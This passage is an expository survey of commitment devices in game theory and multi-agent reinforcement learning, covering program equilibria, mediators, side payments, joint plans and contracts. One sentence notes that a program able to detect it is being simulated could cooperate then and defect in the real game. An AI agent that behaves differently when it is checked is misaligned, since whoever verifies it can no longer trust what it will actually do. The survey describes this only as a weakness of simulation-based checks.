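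Suppose the plan is for both players to cooperate when the fractional part of the sum of their submitted numbers is 0.75 or less, and for Row to defect while Column cooperates when it is higher. If both submit 0.9, the sum is 1.8 and the fractional part is 0.8, so Row defects. Over many draws, Row averages -0.75 and Column -1.5. Column cannot bias the draw, because if Row picks its number at random, every fractional part is equally likely whatever number Column submits. Column also cannot gain by submitting a different plan, because Row would then defect and Column would get at most -2.

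Using these devices is voluntary, so a player can still choose any action of the original game unconditionally, and the opponent's device cannot respond to which action the player chose. The theorem assumes that both players know all the payoffs and that the devices never fail or misread each other. It extends to more than two players if those punishing a deviator can coordinate. Attaining every payoff exactly usually requires infinitely many devices, but a finite set can come arbitrarily close.

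Kalai and colleagues define their devices mathematically and do not say who would build them. Zhu and colleagues point out that agents would have to reveal their commitment strategies to one another, which may be impractical.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs offer one way to build such devices. In Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program as text. A program equilibrium is a set of programs from which no player can gain by submitting a different one. Both players can reach cooperation by submitting this program:

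    IF my program is identical to the other player's program
        THEN cooperate
        ELSE defect

The program only compares its own text with the other program's, so it always finishes and never has to predict what the other program will do. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If only one player submits it, it defects, and the other player gets -2 at best.

Tennenholtz extended the method to any finite game with any number of players. Each program contains the agreed action for every player and a punishment for every possible deviator. If player 3 submits a different text, all the other programs play the combination of actions that minimises the most player 3 can get. These programs support every individually rational payoff that players can reach by randomising independently. Players can sometimes get more by coordinating their randomisation. In one of Kalai and colleagues'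 games, two players get an average of 2 each if both fight. A player who gives way gets 0, and a player who fights while the other gives way gets 10. Independent randomisation can give each player at most 3.125, while a shared lottery over who gives way gives each an average of 5.

The text comparison is brittle because an extra space or a renamed variable is enough to make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) judges that players are unlikely to reach this equilibrium in practice. Two programmers who had the same idea but never agreed on the exact text would fail to cooperate. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013), for example, develops an approach based on reasoning about programs.

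One kind of program cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though each one's action depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S itself.

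If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The proof system can verify this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate. Both then find the proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them and their code differs. Against a program that always defects, no such proof exists in a sound system, so a program using this method defects. The method requires enough computing time to find the proof, and code whose behaviour can be proved.

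Instead of proving things about the other program, a program can run it. If both programs always did this, the simulations would never end. Oesterheld avoids this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one of them cooperates outright, after an average of 20 runs. Each earlier simulation then copies that cooperation, so the two original programs also cooperate.

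With the payoffs above, a program that always defects would average -1.9 against this one, while a program that cooperates would get -1. Cooperation stays the best reply as long as this program's probability of cooperating outright is below one half. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer stress in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation treats two programs alike if they act alike. But a program that could detect when it was being simulated could cooperate then and defect in the real game.

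*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) discusses using trusted execution environments to check that the published code is the code that runs. These environments isolate a program in secure hardware and let outsiders verify cryptographically which code is running, although researchers have demonstrated attacks that leak information from them.

### Mediators

Players who trust the same third party don't need to read each other's code. A mediator publishes a rule and then plays for anyone who delegates to it. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, gives a complete rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

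- If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both.
- If only one player delegates, the mediator defects for that player.

If neither player delegates, both choose their own actions. The payoffs are those in the table above, with "uses the device" replaced by "delegates". Delegating is at least as good as defecting whatever the other player does, and better if the other player delegates. The mediator only has to follow its published rule, and doesn't need the power to punish or to change the payoffs.

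Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, define a mediator for any game. It offers players a contract that specifies what it will play for those who sign, for every combination of choices by those who do not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator only has to know who has signed. In many other games, it can do more if it also observes the actions of the players who did not sign, as a router handling everyone's messages could.

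*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) considers deviations by groups as well as individuals. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. Mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by delegating together. Mutual delegation is one, and a strong equilibrium in a game with a mediator is called a strong mediated equilibrium. This is a reason to expect delegation when players can discuss and coordinate their choices, but agents that choose separately may still both defect.

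Larger groups are harder to satisfy because any subgroup might deviate. Tennenholtz reports a result for symmetric games, in which all players have the same position. If the number of players is divisible by *k*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*), a mediator can support an outcome that has the highest total payoff and that no group of *k* or fewer players can improve on for all its members. Israel's parliament has 120 members, which equals 5!, so a mediator could protect such an outcome there against groups of up to five.

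A joint plan can have a similar effect without a third party choosing the actions. In Zhu and colleagues' version, each player first proposes an action for itself. Everyone then sees all the proposals and decides whether to accept them, and the plan binds the players only if all accept. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can propose cooperation and accept only if the other has proposed it too. If Column proposes defection, Row refuses and is free to defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and it is better for both players than mutual defection. The environment still has to enforce an accepted plan.

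### Promised payments

Players can also change each other's incentives by promising money. In an example from Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes a binding promise to pay the other 1 for cooperating. Defecting then gains a player nothing, because it gets 1 more from the game but loses the payment of 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, in which the two payments cancel out and each player gets -1. A slightly larger payment would make cooperation strictly better whatever the other player did.

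Even self-interested players can make these promises in this game. If Column promises to pay for cooperation, Row's best alternative is to defect and pay Column at least 1 to cooperate. That leaves Row with no more than -1, so Row gains nothing by changing its promise.

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows how this can fail in another dilemma, where two people can each pay for part of a public good.

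| | Column contributes | Column keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 2, 2 | -1, 4 |
| Row keeps the money | 4, -1 | 0, 0 |

A player gains 2 by keeping the money if the other contributes, but only 1 if the other does not. To make both contribute, each must therefore offer the other player 2 for contributing. Suppose Column makes this offer, but Row promises to pay Column 1.1 for every contribution that either of them makes. The payments change the game as follows.

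| | Column contributes | Column keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | -0.1, 3.1 |
| Row keeps the money | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Row's promise cancels part of the reward that Column offered, so Row now does better to keep the money whatever Column does. Column knows this and contributes, because 0.1 is better than 0. Row gets 2.9 instead of the 2 it would get from mutual contribution, while the players' total falls from 4 to 3.

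Jackson and Wilkie derive a general test for two players. A player's solo payoff is the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. An outcome can last only if it gives both players at least their solo payoffs, because otherwise one of them would change its promises. In the public-good game, each solo payoff is 3, but the players' combined payoff can never exceed 4. No outcome passes the test, so the players randomise over their promises. The result is inefficient even though both players know everything about the game and every promise is enforceable.

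Promises can also make outcomes worse in games that already have a good equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues consider a version of Chicken in which Row gets 1 and Column gets 2 if Row swerves and Column goes straight. If Column swerves and Row goes straight, Row gets 2 and Column gets 0. Row promises to pay Column 20 if Row swerves and Column goes straight. If Column goes straight, Row would then rather crash and lose 10 than swerve and pay 20, so Column has to swerve. Row gets 2 and never pays. The promise works like Schelling's house buyer's bet, and it lowers the players' total payoff from 3 to 2.

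### Acceptance and small steps

One remedy is to give every player a vote on the promises before they take effect. If anyone votes no, all the promises are void and everyone plays the original game. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each player chooses A or B.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 0, 0 | -2, -2 |
| Row plays B | -2, -2 | 10, -3 |

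(A, A) is the only equilibrium, although Row could share its gain from (B, B) and leave both players better off. Without a vote, Row would promise Column just over 1 for playing B. Column would then prefer B to A if Row played B, but would end with about -2, which is worse than the 0 it gets at (A, A). With a vote, Column can reject that promise, and the players can agree on a payment of 6 instead, which gives Row 4 and Column 3. In general, a vote can sustain any payoffs that have the highest possible total and leave every player better off than in some equilibrium of the original game.

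Geffner and colleagues consider this power to cancel other people's binding contracts unrealistic, so they propose that players commit in small steps instead. In each round, players can add binding promises up to a fixed cap, and another round follows only if everyone agrees. With a cap of 1, Row promises to pay 1 more for (B, B) in each of six rounds, after which both play B and again get 4 and 3. If either player departs from this path, both stop adding promises and play A. Because of the cap, neither player can add enough in a single round to stop (A, A) from being an equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from certain degenerate cases, small steps can sustain the same payoffs as the vote.

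A weakness of the threat to return to (A, A) is that it depends on both players expecting the worse of two equilibria. After four promises, (B, B) is already an equilibrium, and it would give Row 6 and Column 1. If Row stopped there, playing A would punish Row but would also lower Column's payoff by 1. If the players could talk again at that point, they might settle for (B, B), which would give Row a reason to stop early. Subgame perfection does not rule out the threat, because A is a best reply to A.

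*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players reach efficiency more often, in one sense, when they take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously. Acceptance is also central to work on reward-transfer contracts for learning agents, which has its own theorem for Markov games.

### Private information

So far each player has known the other's payoffs, but in a Bayesian game players have private information, such as how much a buyer values a house. Françoise Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the folk theorem to players who make conditional commitments after learning their own information. The attainable payoffs must be feasible and individually rational given what each player knows. They must also be incentive compatible, meaning no player could gain by acting as if its information were different.

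Incentive compatibility can rule out efficient outcomes. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 may pretend to value it at $16,000 to get a lower price. If the seller needs $17,000, the pretence can prevent a sale that would have benefited both. Proving the true value would remove the seller's doubt, but the seller could then demand nearly $20,000.

In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let players make disclosure conditional. The buyer's device could reveal the $20,000 valuation only to a device committed to splitting the gain. Such devices can make possible efficient outcomes that incentive compatibility would otherwise exclude. An earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, contains examples in which being able to reveal information unconditionally is not enough. The approach depends on the other side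 being able to trust the disclosures.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how programs could carry this out, building on Oesterheld's simulation method. They had to ensure that the simulations terminate when there are more than two players, and to handle cases where a program cannot decide whether to cooperate until it knows other players' private information.

Schlegel and Sun study commitments to forget. Someone selling a secret cannot let the buyer inspect it first, because the buyer would then have no reason to pay. The seller could safely let a program on secure hardware inspect the secret if the program would verifiably delete it whenever the buyer declined.

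Commitments can pass information between players who cannot talk. In Kalai and colleagues' example, a treasure is equally likely to be at player 1's home, player 2's home or a third place. Each player knows only whether it is at their own home, and both must be at the right place to dig it up. Without communication, they can succeed at most two thirds of the time. Suppose each player instead chooses between two commitment devices. A stubborn device keeps the player at home. A flexible one sends the player to the other's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise, they always find it.

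### Which equilibrium the players reach

A folk theorem shows that an outcome can last once everyone expects it, but not how the players come to expect it. The same theorem usually supports many other outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, conditional devices can sustain mutual cooperation, continued defection, and plans that let one player exploit the other part of the time. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can all sustain any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game, but it also reports large differences in how much cooperation each produced among language models.

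Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with a vast number of contracts. A sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. If they don't talk first, they will probably choose different contracts. Cheap talk can solve this, because once they have agreed on a contract, neither gains by signing another. Cheap talk works less well when they disagree about which contract is best, since each may hold out for the one they prefer.

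Geffner and colleagues suggest a default in these cases, such as splitting the gain equally. They acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee players will find an efficient outcome, but they expect the risk to be limited. Promises in the first round are small and anyone can stop after it, so a bad equilibrium cannot be much worse than the original ones. They also cite evidence that people tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their interests are aligned, though artificial agents may not do the same.

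A designer can instead try to remove the bad equilibria. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018) proves that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, whereas the folk theorem allows a wide range of outcomes. Tennenholtz describes how a reliable outsider can also steer players to a chosen equilibrium by promising payments for outcomes that then never occur. In the game with the mediator, the outsider could promise 0.1 to any player who delegates when the other does not. Delegating would then be strictly better whatever the other player did, so both would delegate and the outsider would pay nothing.

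Whether agents that learn by trial and error adopt a commitment device depends largely on how often they happen to make matching commitments. With the single device in the first table, an agent whose partner chooses among the three options at random averages -1 by using the device and about -1.33 by defecting, so early experience favours the device. If there are instead 100 versions of the device, each of which cooperates only with copies of itself, and the partner picks one of them at random, any one version beats plain defection by only 0.01 on average. A learning algorithm could easily miss that difference among the random variation in its rewards. If the partner has already settled on defection, using the device gains nothing.

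## Training agents with binding plans and mediators

An agent that learns by trial and error tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to higher rewards. It does not analyse the game it is playing. Policy-gradient methods estimate how the agent's average reward would change if its policy changed slightly, then move the policy in the direction that raises the reward.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, let *x* be the probability that Row cooperates and *y* the probability that Column does. Row's average payoff is 2*y* - *x* - 2, so Row gains by lowering *x* whatever *y* is. Column's cooperation raises Row's payoff by 2, while Row's own cooperation lowers it by 1. But changing *x* does not affect *y*, so Row's gradient does not include the benefit of Column's cooperation. The same is true for Column, and both end up defecting.

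Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) prove this for the average behaviour of a population in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*. Their agents converge to pure defection whether they keep the same partner or meet a new one every round. Keeping a partner does not help because each agent's policy is a single probability of cooperating, which cannot depend on what the partner did last time.

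Agents whose policies respond to a partner's last move also often learn to defect, but not always. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 learners, each with one probability of cooperating after a partner cooperated and another after a partner defected. They all learned to defect when they adjusted their policies at the same rate, but when the rates varied, the population settled on reciprocating cooperation and sometimes forgiving defection. Slow learners made this possible because they were still reciprocating cooperation after the population had stopped forgiving defection. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) similarly reports that two agents using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection depending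 on their learning parameters.

Agents therefore often learn to defect under independent learning, in which each agent trains on its own reward and treats the others as part of its environment. A designer can leave the agents selfish and add a commitment device to the environment.

### Contracts to take particular actions

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which players compete for a fixed total. With three players, two can gain at the third's expense by working together, but each may be tempted to betray the other. In 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games, one player could create this kind of social dilemma for the other two by sticking to a fixed policy.

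Their main test was a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. When no player has any of its own chips left, the player holding the most chips wins a prize of 1, and tied winners share it. If everyone throws their chips away, each player gets a third of the prize. Two players who swap chips get half each and leave the other player with nothing, but a player who accepts a chip and gives none back can win the whole prize.

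Three independent learners quickly came to throw away all their chips. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one learner with a program that copied another's moves. The copied learner began giving the program chips, and the two shared the prize. The learners could take advantage of a partner that reciprocated, but they did not learn to reciprocate on their own.

The contract mechanism adds a second decision to every step. Each player names a partner, an action it wants from that partner and an action it promises in return, or offers no contract. If two players' offers match, the environment blocks every action except the promised ones. Each agent's network has a separate output for contract offers, trained on the game's own rewards.

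When two agents could sign contracts and the third could not, the two learned to share the prize. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, signed more contracts and threw away fewer chips, but their rewards became more erratic during training. Because the prize is always 1, the contracts added no reward and only let two players take the third player's share. A working commitment device can therefore harm those outside the agreement.

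### Learning under penalties

Blocking actions is a hard commitment device. Hughes and colleagues also tried a soft one, in which an agent had six steps to carry out its promise and lost 1, the value of the whole prize, if it failed. Agents trained from scratch with the soft device tend to learn not to sign contracts. They act almost at random at first, so they break most of their contracts and are penalized, and they stop signing before they are able to keep a promise.

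To prevent this, Hughes and colleagues forced agents to make randomly chosen offers during training. Whenever two agents were free to sign, the environment picked a contract and made each of them propose it with at least 50% probability. The agents first learned to sign contracts to throw chips away, then contracts to exchange them. In test games without forced offers, pairs of agents still formed alliances, but they gave away fewer chips than under unbreakable contracts. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this was because agents sometimes broke their promises, so some of the original fear and greed remained.

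Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, found that penalties can also be too large. In their simulation, four identical countries decide every year for 70 years how much to spend on limiting climate change. Each year they exchange promises and requests about methane cuts, accept or reject them, and then act. A country that does less than it agreed pays a fixed penalty.

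| Penalty | Total reward over three training runs | Highest average effort accepted (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | -89.5 to -88.2 | not reported |
| Low | -85.9 to -85.1 | 0.68 |
| Medium | -85.6 to -85.3 | 0.83 |
| High | -88.5 to -85.7 | 0.32 |

For comparison, the countries would get -87.1 if they all made the same fixed effort. Under the low penalty, they broke between 5 and 15 of their 69 commitments. The medium penalty ended the violations, while the high penalty made countries avoid ambitious promises. A larger penalty doesn't hurt a player that is certain to keep its promises, but a learner breaks some promises while exploring, so a larger penalty makes every promise riskier. Because there were only three runs and they differed widely, the results are weak evidence of which penalty is best.

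### Mediators that learn

In the theory of mediated equilibrium, mediators follow a fixed rule worked out in advance. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the mediator alongside the agents. Their mediator can use a different policy for each possible group of delegating agents and is trained to maximise that group's total reward.

This simple objective was enough to produce cooperation in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents cooperated less than 1% of the time without a mediator. When one was available, each agent delegated to it about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate when both agents had delegated (98% of the time) and to defect when only one had (99%), which is almost exactly the rule that Tennenholtz wrote by hand.

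With three players, the same objective encourages free-riding. In Ivanov and colleagues' public goods game, each player can contribute 1 to a pot, which is doubled and divided equally. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If only two delegate, the mediator still does best for them by contributing, and each gains 1/3. The third player gains 4/3 without contributing, so it has no reason to join.

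Ivanov and colleagues added two constraints. An agent that delegates must expect at least as much as it would get by staying out, and an agent that stays out must not expect more than it would get by joining. The mediator can satisfy both in the three-player game by contributing only 75% of the time when two players have delegated. The outsider then averages 4/3 × 0.75 = 1, the same as if it had joined. The two delegating players average 0.25, which is still above zero.

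During training, each constraint has an adjustable weight. If an agent would do better outside the group, the mediator gives that agent's reward more weight when choosing its action. If an outsider is doing too well, the mediator starts counting the outsider's reward against its own objective. The weights keep changing until the constraints roughly hold. To adjust them, the mediator has to estimate what each agent would have earned had it chosen differently, which requires everyone's observations and rewards during training.

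The next table gives average rewards on a scale where 0 is the worst result and 1 the best.

| Players | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The unconstrained three-player result is close to what one free-riding player would produce. With constraints, the mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time when two players delegated, close to the ideal 75%. In the larger games, agents mostly avoided the unconstrained mediator, while more than 90% delegated to the constrained one.

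The constraint on members matters when the group's interest conflicts with one member's. In another game, mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, but the second player can sacrifice itself, leaving itself with 0 and giving the first player 5. A mediator that only maximises the total chooses the sacrifice, so the second player refuses to delegate. The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%. This gave the second player an average of about 1.2, which was enough to make delegating worthwhile, and both players almost always delegated.

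### How long a delegation lasts

Ivanov and colleagues also varied how long an agent had to stay with the mediator after delegating. In a two-step game, mutual cooperation gives the first player -1 and the second player 4 in step one, then gives both 2 in step two. Mutual defection gives both 0 in each step. When agents could decide separately at each step, the first player delegated only 1% of the time in step one. When delegation covered both steps, it delegated 99% of the time, because cooperating in both steps gives it a total of 1, compared with 0 for mutual defection.

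Longer delegation helped even more in a ten-turn public goods game with three players, where contributions could grow from turn to turn. When agents decided every turn whether to delegate, the average reward was 0.15 under the unconstrained mediator and 0.48 under the constrained one. When they decided once for the whole game, the averages were 0.96 and 0.99. Most of the gain therefore came from longer commitment, and the constraints added little once agents could not leave.

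Ivanov and colleagues compared their mediators only with each other and with having no mediator. They chose games with obvious best outcomes, so that the hard part was persuading agents to delegate. The experiments do not show whether a mediator could also discover good joint behaviour in a complicated environment.

### A mediator that only chooses the leader

In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) gave the mediator much less control. It only decides which agent leads at each stage and never acts on an agent's behalf. Its goal is to maximize the worst-off agent's reward.

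Their version of Chicken shows how this can change behaviour. A leader who goes straight gets 7 and leaves the follower with 2, while a leader who brakes gives both players 6. Over four rounds, two selfish agents who take turns leading and always go straight get 18 each, but they would get 24 each if they always braked. The mediator tracks past rewards and can let leaders who have behaved fairly lead again, which gives an agent that wants to keep leading a reason to brake.

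This incentive disappears in the last round, when there is no future leadership to win, so agents could still defect then. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore let the mediator threaten to move reward between agents at the end of the game. With both incentives, the worst-off agent got the best possible result in Chicken with two and four players, and nearly the best in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In both games, the full method did better than a fixed leader, alternating leaders or leaders chosen by vote.

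Another experiment used a game in which agents gather resources on a grid. Some resources give the leader 5 and the follower 1, while others give both 4. When every agent preferred to lead the group to an unfair resource, only the full method consistently produced fair choices. In an easier two-player version, choosing the right leader was enough.

These agents cannot choose whether to use the mediator. The method also assumes that followers always play their immediate best response and that everyone knows what it will be. In the matrix games, the leader's action therefore determines the outcome, which removes much of the difficulty of getting two independent learners to cooperate.

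### Proposing, committing and acting

The Markov commitment game of Zhu and colleagues needs no mediator. It repeats their propose-and-accept procedure at every step of a Markov game, and each agent learns three policies:

- The proposal policy sees the current state and proposes an action for the agent itself.
- The commitment policy sees the state and everyone's proposals, and accepts or rejects the joint plan.
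- The action policy sees only the state, and chooses what to do if anyone has rejected the plan.

In Hughes and colleagues' contracts, two agents had to suggest the same pair of actions before it became binding. Here each agent proposes only its own part and can then judge the whole plan before accepting it.

Zhu and colleagues train these policies with differentiable commitment learning, which differs from independent learning mainly in how it handles proposals. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect if there is no plan. Suppose also that Column proposes to cooperate and Row will accept any plan. Let *s* be the probability that Column accepts if Row also proposes cooperation, and *t* the probability that Column accepts if Row proposes defection. Row averages -2 + *s* from proposing cooperation and -2 + 2*t* from proposing defection, so proposing cooperation is better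 only if *s* is more than twice *t*. If Column's decision did not depend on Row's proposal, *s* and *t* would be equal and Row would do better to propose defection.

Row's best proposal thus depends on how Column's commitment policy reacts to it. An independent learner can learn this from its rewards, but those rewards are noisy and Column's policy keeps changing. Differentiable commitment learning instead calculates how a small change in Row's proposal would alter Column's chance of accepting, and how that would alter Row's reward. The gradient therefore passes through the other agents' commitment decisions. A yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, so during training the method replaces it with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax.

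In the centralised version, agents calculate these effects using each other's actual policies. In the decentralised version, each agent builds its own models of the others but still uses their rewards to do so.

An optional term penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting without a plan. Zhu and colleagues added it because agents that explore too little can get stuck in mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium. With this term, agents no longer learn only from their own rewards, because their proposals are also penalised for other agents' losses. Agents can still reject any plan that does not benefit them.

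### Results in two-player games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with differentiable commitment learning converged to mutual cooperation, with a total payoff of -2. Agents trained with the decentralised version did too, after larger swings early in training. Independent learners and agents using reward-transfer contracts converged to mutual defection. Agents with Ivanov and colleagues' unconstrained mediator came second, while those with the constrained mediator settled on neither cooperation nor defection.

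Zhu and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves, using released code for the mediator and the contracts. The constrained mediator was less successful in their tests than in Ivanov and colleagues' own experiments, which used other games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the mediator estimated the agents' rewards inaccurately and that its changing weights may have made training unstable. They also say that the contract method failed without a specially chosen set of contracts. The comparison shows that their own method worked well in this setup, but it is weaker evidence about how the other methods would perform if their developers tuned them.

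The grid game tests the method over 16 steps. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of four squares and move forward or backward at each step. For every square an agent has advanced from its starting end, it earns 1 per step and the other agent loses 2. If both cross to the far end, each gets 3 - 6 = -3 per step, whereas each gets 0 if both stay where they started. The agents trained with differentiable commitment learning gradually learned to stay, and the other methods did not converge to cooperation.

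The third game has no single-step deal that helps both players.

| | Column plays A1 | Column plays A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A1 | 0, 0 | -1, 2 |
| Row plays A2 | 2, -1 | 0, 0 |

A2 is better for each player whatever the other does, so both play it and get 0. Any other outcome in a single step either leaves both with 0 or makes one of them worse off. Over two steps, they can take turns playing A2 while the other plays A1, which gives each a total of 2 - 1 = 1. Zhu and colleagues let agents propose and accept plans covering several steps, and the agents learned to alternate, earning much more than agents using the other methods. As with Ivanov and colleagues' mediator, the length of the commitment was essential, because no one-step plan was acceptable to both agents.

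### Public goods with up to ten agents

Zhu and colleagues also trained groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents on a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, using the version with the extra proposal term. The agents accepted more than 99% of joint plans at every group size. Training took 4 hours with two agents and 32 hours with ten.

A high acceptance rate does not mean that everyone contributed. If the game divides the pot equally, as is standard, each contribution of 1 adds 0.5 to the group's total reward. The reported totals then imply the following numbers of contributors.

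| Agents | Plans accepted | Total reward | Implied contributors | Fewest contributors at which each still gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 7.3 | 7 |

The last two columns are almost the same. With four contributors out of five, each contributor gains 1.5 × 4/5 - 1 = 0.2, while the fifth agent gains 1.2. The contributors would get 0 if they rejected the plan and everyone then defected, so they do better to accept. With three contributors, each would lose 0.1 and should reject. These averages suggest that agents in the larger groups learned to free-ride inside the agreement, up to the point where the others would have refused it. Requiring everyone's consent protects each agent from a loss, but it does not ensure that the agents divide the contributions fairly or reach the highest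 total payoff.

### What agents do without a joint commitment

The separate action policy shows what the agents learned to do when no plan was in force. During training in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the probabilities of proposing and accepting mutual cooperation rose to about 1, while the probability of cooperating without a mutual commitment fell to 0.

The training method partly explains this. The action policy learns only from steps on which an agent rejected the plan, so cooperation under accepted plans can't make it more cooperative. On the rejected steps, the agents play an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always gives an agent a higher reward. Once the agents accept nearly every plan, the action policy gets almost no further training.

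Each agent accepts mutual cooperation partly because it expects the other to defect without a plan. If Row cooperated even without a plan, Column could reject the plan, defect and get 0 instead of -1. In the equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues use in their proof, both action policies therefore defect when there is no plan.

The agents' commitment policies were selfish in the same way. They accepted plans for mutual cooperation and plans in which they would defect while the other cooperated, but rejected plans in which they would be exploited. Against a partner that always proposed defection, they rejected the plan and defected. Zhu and colleagues present this as robustness to malicious agents. But the action policy takes only the state as input, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one state. An agent would therefore also defect against a partner that had proposed cooperation, if the plan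 failed for any reason.

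## Training agents with enforceable reward transfers

Hughes and colleagues' contracts and Zhu and colleagues' joint plans commit agents to particular actions. A designer can instead leave every action available and let agents agree on payments that make some actions more attractive. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, call such an agreement a formal contract. In their example for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects pays the other 1.5, so the payments cancel out if both defect. The contract changes the payoffs as follows.

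| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | -1, -1 | -1.5, -1.5 |
| Row defects | -1.5, -1.5 | -2, -2 |

Cooperating now earns a player 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium. With a payment of *t*, a player gains *t* - 1 by cooperating instead of defecting, so any payment above 1 would have the same effect.

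Both players have a reason to sign the contract. If either refuses, they play the original game, both defect, and each gets -2. If both sign, each gets -1. Neither has to trust the other's word, because under the contract each will want to cooperate.

Here one player proposes the whole contract, and it takes effect only if the other accepts. If each player instead promised to pay the other 1.5 for cooperating, the payoffs would be the same, but each player would choose its own promise alone.

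### Contracts in a Markov game

Christoffersen and colleagues add contracts to any Markov game in three stages:

- One agent, fixed in advance, proposes a contract from a given set. It can also propose the null contract, which transfers nothing.
- The other agents accept or reject it. A single rejection cancels it.
- The agents play the original game. If they all accepted, the contract stays in force until the game ends.

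A contract *θ* gives each agent *i* a transfer *θᵢ*(*s*, *a*) for every state *s* and joint action *a*. The transfers always add up to zero, so a contract moves reward between agents without creating any. Agent *i* receives its original reward plus the transfer, *Rᵢ*(*s*, *a*) + *θᵢ*(*s*, *a*). A contract can also include a one-off payment on signing.

Agents cannot breach these contracts, because the contracts change the rewards. A player who defects under the 1.5 contract still complies with it, but receives 1.5 less reward than without it. The environment makes the transfer automatically, so no player can refuse it, delay it or dispute what happened. The contract is therefore a soft commitment device with an enforcement probability of 1. Agents trained this way never decide whether to make the transfer, so their training doesn't indicate what they would do if it were optional.

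Cleanup, a standard test game, shows why reward transfers can work where promises of actions fail. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. An agent would not sign a contract that only required it to clean while another agent ate the apples. It might sign one that also transferred reward to it for each piece of waste it removed, and the other agent could supply that reward from what it earned by eating the extra apples.

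Gifting, an earlier proposal, lets agents give each other reward at any step without letting them commit to it. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Wang and colleagues that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a gift made after a round cannot affect what the other player did and only lowers the giver's own reward, so selfish players give nothing. Both players can foresee this, so the possibility of gifts gives neither a reason to cooperate.

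### Why every equilibrium is efficient

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if all agents observe the full state and the set of contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts achieves the highest total reward possible in the original game. This result is stronger than the commitment folk theorem, which allows many bad outcomes as equilibria.

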